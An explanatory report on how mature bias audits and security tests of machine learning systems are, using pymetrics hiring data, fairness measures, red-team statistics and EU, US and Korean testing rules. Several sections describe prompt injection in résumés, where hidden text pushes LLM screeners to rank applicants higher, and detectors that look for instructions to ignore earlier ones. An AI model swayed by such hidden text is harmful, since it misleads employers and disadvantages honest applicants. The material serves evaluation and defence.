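# How mature are bias audits and security tests of machine learning systems?

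## What bias audits and security tests do, and how to judge a method's maturity

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a machine learning system's data, outputs or effects differ between groups of people in ways that need justifying. In a security test, someone plays the attacker to find out whether an outsider could mislead the system, corrupt it or make it leak data. Lawmakers increasingly expect such tests for high-risk systems, which are those whose uses carry strict legal duties, such as hiring, credit, education or welfare. These duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. It is far from settled whether the tests are good enough to support these duties. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, consistent practices for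 valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### One hiring tool, two questions

The vendor pymetrics, for example, sold a tool that ranked job applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied its records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics built a model, which is a formula that a computer fits to examples rather than one a programmer writes. The examples, called training data, were the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, used as the pattern to look for, and random profiles from the pymetrics database, used as the contrast. For each new applicant, the model produced an output, a score between 0 and 1. A decision threshold turned the score into an action.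 The tool recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 and did not recommend those who scored below it, who were probably rejected without human review.

Bias can enter at several of these points. If an employer's current staff come mostly from one group, the model may learn a pattern that fits that group better. Moving the threshold also changes how many people from each group pass.

A bias auditor may check whether the tool recommends applicants of one race less often than applicants of another. Race is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome. For pymetrics, it was 58.3% for white applicants, the highest of any group, and 52.5% for Black applicants. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which gives 0.90 for Black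 applicants. Under US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look if the gap is also statistically significant, so the tool passes on these totals.

Security testers, by contrast, check whether an applicant can rise in the ranking without being any better suited to the job. This matters most where a language model reads the résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ. About 1% contained text that software reads but people don't see, such as white letters on a white page or type one point high. Hiding text this way is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text in a language model's input to make it act against its intended use. In controlled experiments for *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language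 Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text that contained no new qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's rank when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

Before testing, a security tester writes down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who wants a better ranking, knows that employers screen résumés by machine but not how the screening works, and has full control over the résumé file. NIST's catalogue of attacks (2025) separates attacks at the training stage, where the attacker tampers with data or code, from attacks on a finished system, where the attacker crafts inputs or uses repeated queries to extract information about the training data.

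### What the tester can see

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also includes the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), the code and the data. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classify access to code and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. A company may well share its records while withholding the weights.

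Black-box access is enough for much of a bias audit, because much of the work is counting. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. From the recommendations alone, they found that at least one model would have recommended each applicant, including people the tool had actually rejected for every job they applied for.

The same limit is more serious for security tests. Sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), so the result depends on which techniques the tester tries. Developers decide how much access outside testers of the most advanced models get, and they frequently allow only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

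### Right and wrong decisions

Many tests give a yes-or-no answer about each case, such as whether a résumé hides text or whether an attack worked. Each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on what it was and whether it was correct. The counts below follow from the rates that Zhang and colleagues report for PromptArmor, a general-purpose prompt injection detector, on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which hid text.

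| | Résumé hides text | Résumé is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 7 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) |
| Detector passes it | 93 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,895 (true negatives) |

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the test flags, here 7 of 100, or 7%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 5 of 9,900, or about 0.05%. A reader needs both rates because overall accuracy can mislead. PromptArmor was right on 99% of the résumés, but a detector that never flagged anything would also be right on 99%. Another detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100 real cases, but it flagged nearly every résumé, and fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. The trial's 100 real cases were all ones that both of the team's own detectors had caught and a person had confirmed, so the trial doesn't measure how well a method finds hidden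 text that those two miss.

The same two rates can distort a security test, because somebody or something has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. If attacks truly succeed at a rate α, the attack success rate that a tester measures will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

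where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose attacks really work 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate comes to about 5.9%, nearly six times the truth. In an example from the paper, two systems are equally easy to attack, at 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. They still come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two.

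Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of many repetitions of the test, provided its assumptions hold. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a common misreading is that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside the one range that a study reports.

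The width of a confidence interval can matter more than the estimate itself. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both their detectors had passed, found no hidden text, and took this as a sign that misses are rare. But with zero found in 100, the 95% upper limit on the share of passed résumés with hidden text is about 3%. That would be some 1,800 missed résumés, compared with roughly 720 that the detectors correctly caught in the same batch, so the team is right to call its 1% figure a lower bound.

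### Estimating an average and searching for the worst case

A bias audit estimates a quantity in a population, such as the rate at which a tool recommends Black applicants for a given kind of job. The records are a sample, so more records bring the estimate closer to the true rate, and one odd case hardly changes it. The auditor has to say which population the estimate describes. Similarly, NIST notes in its report AI 800-3 that a model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions developers use to score their models, can differ meaningfully from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions.

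A security test searches for the worst case. Because the attacker chooses the input, a system that behaves well on average is still vulnerable if the attacker can find an input that makes it behave badly. One successful attack proves that such an input exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to expose its faults, as a type of "existence proof".

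Finding no failures proves much less than finding one, and Kaur (2026) quantifies the difference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a tester sends a language model 520 harmful prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, and the model refuses every time, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would pass the same test without a failure 59% of the time.

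An attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 0.57%, a rate the clean result could not rule out, the chance of at least one success in 400 tries is about 90%. This assumes that the attacker's inputs resemble the tester's. The calculation puts no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of input, and Kaur found the prompts in two popular benchmarks to be about three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' queries.

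Clean results still have value, as Kaur argues. A model that failed on 1 in 100 prompts would pass all 520 only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a fault that common. But the test can miss rarer faults, which a patient attacker could still find and exploit.

A skilled search can also provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure of that campaign is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that reveal no fault, when the fault being tested for appears once in 1,000 prompts. But the two percentages are hard to know. To learn the first, a tester needs a positive control, which is a run of the same attack on a model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models, but almost none report how often their attacks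 succeed on them.

Mathematics cannot fill the gap at present either. Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but, as NIST notes, the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Many defences are used only because they appear to work.

### Five questions about a method

Five questions are more useful for judging a method's maturity than its age, popularity or availability as a software package. People use those criteria, but they don't help a regulator who has to rely on the result.

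1. What can it detect? This is the question of validity, whether a test measures the thing its users say it measures. An impact ratio can reveal that a tool recommends one group less often. It cannot reveal whether the people it recommends turn out to be good at the job.

2. How often does it miss, and how often does it raise a false alarm? Nobody can answer without some cases where the truth is known, such as hand-checked résumés or a positive control.

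3. Does a repeat give the same result? A test can be wrong in the same way every time, or wrong in a different way each time; *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) assigns the first kind of error to validity and the second to reliability. Technical standards depend on repeatable methods. As *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains, they assume that independent parties can apply a method and get consistent results, and since many AI techniques involve chance, somebody has to define how much variation is acceptable. Red-teaming has a harder time here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the things that can significantly change the outcome.

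4. Does it work in other domains? PromptArmor looks for commands such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Over 90% of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés contained no command at all, only extra skills and invented experience, which goes a long way towards explaining the 93 misses. Owotogbe and colleagues state the general rule for robustness: evidence from one type of change does not establish that a system will withstand another.

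5. Does it have a defensible acceptance criterion? This is a limit, fixed before the test, that decides whether a result passes. An image classifier might have to keep a stated minimum accuracy under a stated amount of noise. To be defensible, the limit needs a reason why it is that number and not another.

The US limit of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, does well on some of these questions and badly on others. It is set in writing before any audit begins. Two people with the same records and the same grouping will compute the same ratio, and Bommasani and colleagues' overall results agreed with those that pymetrics researchers had published earlier. The ratio can also be calculated outside employment, but the 0.8 comes from employment guidance, so a bank would need its own reasons for using it.

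A fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, as Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. If a tool recommends 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.70 and the tool fails, though chance alone often produces a gap that large. If it recommends 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, though a difference of 900 people is very unlikely to be due to chance. The added requirement of statistical significance addresses the false alarms but not the missed disparities.

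The rule's result also depends on how the auditor groups the records. Bommasani and colleagues applied the rule to each position separately, in line with US guidance on assessing discrimination job by job. Of the positions with enough data, 10.62% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Without a statistical correction for testing hundreds of positions at once, the share of positions showing adverse impact rises to 17.6%. The same records and the same 0.8 limit can therefore yield a clean pass, a failure at about one position in ten or a failure at more than one in six, depending on choices that the limit does not specify.

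## What the law requires tests of high-risk systems to show

Few laws go into as much detail about testing as the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024. Most of its testing duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law.

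A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the duties if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, such as tools that rank job applicants, cannot be exempted this way. For products, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to narrow the high-risk category. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

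### Risk, data and resistance to attack

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for the whole life of the system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires an acceptance criterion but lets the provider set it, and it contains no figure comparable to the American four-fifths rule.

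Under Article 10, the training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

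A tool can pass a check of its data and still recommend one group less often, but other provisions of the Act cover its outputs. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so it falls under Article 9. The technical documentation, which is where a bias auditor's work ends up, must also describe the metrics that the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and include the test logs and dated, signed test reports.

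Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the system must keep up throughout its life. The provider states the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity means withstanding outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against five things:

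- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components that the developer trains further
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting personal data from a model
- flaws in the model itself.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This applies only to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers.

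Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and representative. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties do not require an employer to commission a bias audit of a hiring tool it buys.

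### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law generally forbids processing special categories of personal data, which include data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an auditor can study those under the ordinary rules.

Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced that paragraph with a wider exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that bias can also come from how a deployer acts, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as those that score permit applications, can exclude groups from public services. The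 added users may rely on the exception, but it does not require them to look for bias.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and the auditor must be unable to check for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The organisation must restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Other parties may not receive or access the data. Read literally, this last condition makes it hard for a company to give ethnicity records to an outside auditor, although its own staff could use them to check for bias.

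### Who assesses the system, and from when

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone has to assess whether it conforms to the Act. In hiring, credit, education and welfare, the provider does this itself. In other areas, the Act sometimes requires a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority.

| System | Duties start | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
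| Annex III uses other than biometrics | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the law on that product prescribes |

The Act's rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They also took machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

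Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements, including those on data and cybersecurity.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for years. The Act applies to a system already on the market before the duties take effect only if the provider later changes its design significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that if one unit was on the market by then, the exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. A hiring tool that a vendor first sells in November 2027 and never redesigns would need no test under the Act. Systems intended for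 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

### One harmonised standard so far

Terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" don't specify what a tester should measure. The EU leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Their joint committee JTC 21 handles the standards on AI. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Providers may ignore the standards, but then they must show by other means that they comply.

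The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas, including risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission had made its first request in 2023, and in September 2024 the two standards bodies reported significant delays. The 2025 decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks later, which they also missed. The request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk duties start.

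CEN and CENELEC announced the first standard to appear, EN 18286 on quality management, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have written procedures for testing, among other things. A provider that follows the standard can therefore be presumed to organise its testing properly, but not yet to have representative data or a system that resists attack.

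In its 2025 decision, the European Commission called for the remaining standards to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". It limited the "state of the art" to methods that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental or technologically immature. It told the EU's ombudswoman, in reply to an inquiry, that it will check whether the tests in a standard are reproducible and whether the wording leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". When its staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission can write its own common specifications, but said that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

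### The draft standard on bias

prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026, is the draft that matters most to bias auditors. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its contents. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 covers much more than the race and sex categories used in a typical American audit, including language, property, disability, age and sexual orientation. The provider then chooses and justifies a measure for each risk, and sets its error tolerances before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

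The draft requires a test to show that the system is acceptable, whereas an ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference between groups. A small sample favours the provider in an ordinary test, because a real disparity may go undetected. Under the draft, a small sample should make it harder to pass.

The draft requires providers to test the data and the outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For example, the vendor of a hiring tool would have to check whether the tool recommends women less often than men, and would be advised to check whether fewer women are hired.

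It is debatable how much the draft will constrain providers. Napolitano objects that companies still decide what fairness means and share the bias profile only with the authorities, so a rejected applicant can't find out which measure or tolerance the provider chose. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives the first objection some support, because it defines the subject as including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

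The standard allows this latitude because it has to serve exam scoring as well as credit scoring. In its request, the European Commission conceded that standards cannot always consider each specific purpose, and it asked for a range of options that a manufacturer can assess and choose from. This makes test results hard to compare. Two vendors could both follow the standard correctly but test identical tools under different profiles, and one could pass while the other fails.

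### The draft standard on cybersecurity

Security testers have their own draft, prEN 18282, which went out for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). For most of the attacks in Article 15, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. A separate clause on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and "composite and red-team testing", and ends with acceptance criteria. The part on adversarial testing includes the tester's assumptions about what the attacker knows, which are an element of any threat model.

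According to the draft's introduction, techniques "cannot be equally mature or available for all AI system types and contexts". A provider may therefore use an alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It also does not cover conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers, so a system can do well in these tests and still run on a poorly protected machine.

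The definitions in CEN-CENELEC's draft will affect what testers look for. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that a system later processes. Read literally, this excludes most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés, because that text contained no instructions. A tester might still count such text as an adversarial example, which the draft defines as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. But a provider that tested only for prompt injection as the draft defines it would miss the text.

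### Secrecy in standard-setting

Outsiders have had little chance to see how the committee makes such choices. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents internal, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, that large companies dominated the process. The European Commission replied that drafts are not part of EU law until it cites them. It also said that in a committee survey more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent, but acknowledged that it held no official statistics.

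The Ombudswoman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho made no finding of maladministration and credited the Commission with a meaningful review of finished standards. But she urged it to press for more openness while the standards bodies are still drafting, and made that request public two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The timing matters for the bias standard because its draft can still change.

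### New York City's fixed calculation

New York City took almost the opposite approach to the EU's. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

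If the tool selects people, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. If it gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may omit from the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and doesn't have to examine age or disability.

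The local law sets no pass mark. Pymetrics' overall ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants would go into the published table, as would a ratio of 0.50, and the employer could keep using the tool in either case, although other discrimination laws would still apply. A second auditor with the same records should get the same numbers, which the EU's draft can't guarantee. The local law doesn't require a security test. Compliance by employers and enforcement by the city have both been weak.

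### Other American rules and South Korea

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law covering important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing, education and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The law did not prescribe a fairness measure or require an independent audit. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and that December President Trump criticised it by name in an executive order against state AI laws. Both the timetable and the content were in dispute at the start of 2026, so the 2024 text cannot be relied on to show what a tester in Colorado must do now.

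Other states differ on whether an unequal result is enough to break the law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even if they did not intend it. A Texas law in force since the same month prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. California imposes no general duty to audit hiring tools, but under its employment rules of October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

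The federal government has withdrawn support for disparate impact, the doctrine behind the four-fifths rule. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In November the consumer finance regulator proposed dropping it from the rules on fair lending, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal funds. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Rejected applicants can therefore still sue, and an employer still has reason to know its impact ratios.

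South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas that include hiring, loan screening, health care and public services. Operators must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, arrange human oversight and keep records of these steps. They need only make an effort to assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand, and the act does not require testers to use any particular bias measure or try any particular attack. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

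## Choosing groups, fairness measures and tolerances

Before calculating anything, a bias auditor chooses which groups to compare, which harm to look for, which measure would reveal it and how large a difference to tolerate. Changing one of these choices can reverse the audit's conclusion about the same tool. New York City's rules specify the groups and the measure, while the EU's draft standard leaves most of the choices to the provider.

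Suppose a hiring tool screens 500 applicants from two groups, and the auditor knows who is qualified. This example also ignores chance variation, which a real auditor could not do with a group of 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 160 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20 | 7 |
| All applicants selected | 180 | 31 |

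### Five measures on the same applicants

In the formulas below, P(selected | B) means the share of group B's applicants whom the tool selects. Any other condition after the bar narrows the group.

The impact ratio is P(selected | B) / P(selected | A), or 0.31 / 0.45 = 0.69. It detects exclusion, meaning that one group gets fewer opportunities, whatever the reason. The auditor can calculate it without knowing who is qualified. If the two selection rates are exactly equal, researchers call this statistical parity or demographic parity.

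Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B). Here the tool selects 160 of 200 qualified people in one group and 24 of 30 in the other, which is 80% of each. A gap would mean that the tool passes over qualified people more often in one group.

Equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, adds a second condition: P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B). The tool meets this too, with a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups. The second condition matters much more in welfare fraud detection, where a false positive can lead to an investigation of an innocent person, than in hiring, where it does the applicant little harm. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity alone when false negatives are the greater worry.

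Predictive parity requires P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B). Here the figures are 89% and 77%, so a recommended applicant from group B is less likely to be qualified. An employer who notices may discount all recommendations of applicants from that group, including the 24 who are qualified. Predictive parity is easier to check than equal opportunity, because an employer can see how the people it hired perform but rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

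Calibration applies the same idea to scores. It requires P(qualified | score s, A) = P(qualified | score s, B) for every score s, so that a given score means the same thing in both groups. A calibrated tool can still fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone the tool selects has a score of either 0.95 or 0.65, and those scores are accurate probabilities of being qualified. If 80% of the selected applicants in group A have the higher score, but only 40% in group B, then 89% of those selected from group A will be qualified and 77% of those from group B, as in the example.

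The tool therefore passes equalised odds but fails both the four-fifths rule and predictive parity. A critic can point out that group B's applicants are selected about two-thirds as often, and the vendor can truthfully reply that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from the share of each group that is qualified, called the base rate and written p below. The selection rate is

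p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the tool's true-positive and false-positive rates. For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and for group B 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. With equal error rates, different base rates always produce different selection rates, unless the tool selects qualified and unqualified people equally often and so is useless.

Predictive parity fails for a similar reason. The ratio of qualified to unqualified people among those selected is

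p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

The first fraction is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B, and the second is 8 for both. Multiplying the two fractions gives a ratio of 8 to 1 for group A and about 3.4 to 1 for group B.

Improving one fairness measure can worsen another. Raising the reliability of group B's recommendations to 89% while still selecting 24 qualified people would mean selecting 3 unqualified people instead of 7, which would lower the impact ratio to 0.60. Equalising the selection rates instead would mean selecting 45 people from group B, where only 30 are qualified. At least 15 of the 45 would be unqualified, a false-positive rate of at least 21%. Even a tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have an impact ratio of 0.60.

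In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived an equivalent equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings could both be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each, these base rates would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio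 further.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration in a strict sense, in which 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive cases, in each group. They also asked that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and that negative cases do too. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

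p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x).

If both groups have the same x and y, they must have the same p, unless prediction is perfect. In that case, x is 1, y is 0 and the last fraction is undefined. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to human assessors. Napolitano reports that the EU's draft standard also acknowledges that bias measures cannot all be optimised at once.

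Tolerances can let a tool pass fairness measures that conflict when applied exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but a loose limit such as 0.8 is easier to meet than near-equality. If 38 of group B's applicants were qualified instead of 30, a tool with the same error rates would have an impact ratio of 0.81 and pass both equalised odds and the four-fifths rule.

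### The four-fifths rule as a pass mark

The limit of 0.8 comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school education or an intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued joint guidelines on selection procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing law on adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools.

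Statisticians objected to the four-fifths rule when it was new. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that it could produce large errors, both false alarms and missed disparities. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) calls the rule intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

The ratio depends on who applies. If 90 more unqualified people from group A applied and the tool selected 9 of them, its usual 10%, the ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.80, though nothing would have changed for anyone in group B. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A tool that selects 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, but it rejects the second group five times as often.

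Lawyers object that the four-fifths rule doesn't decide whether an employer broke the law. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. According to Watkins and colleagues, regulators with limited resources use it outside court, while courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Under the statute, a disparity is only the beginning of a case. The employer can defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact. The employer in the example might defend its ratio of 0.69 by pointing out that the tool finds qualified people equally often in both groups.

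The rule lost much of this context when computer scientists adopted it. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", but generalised the 80% limit into a definition that a program can check. Watkins and colleagues trace how popular fairness software then spread the measure under the name "disparate impact". The original rule compares each group with the group that has the highest rate, but the software compares a minority with a majority chosen in advance. If the user named group B as the majority, the ratio would be 0.45 / 0.31 = 1.45, and the tool would pass. In August 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* still called the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" and used a formula in which the privileged group is chosen in advance.

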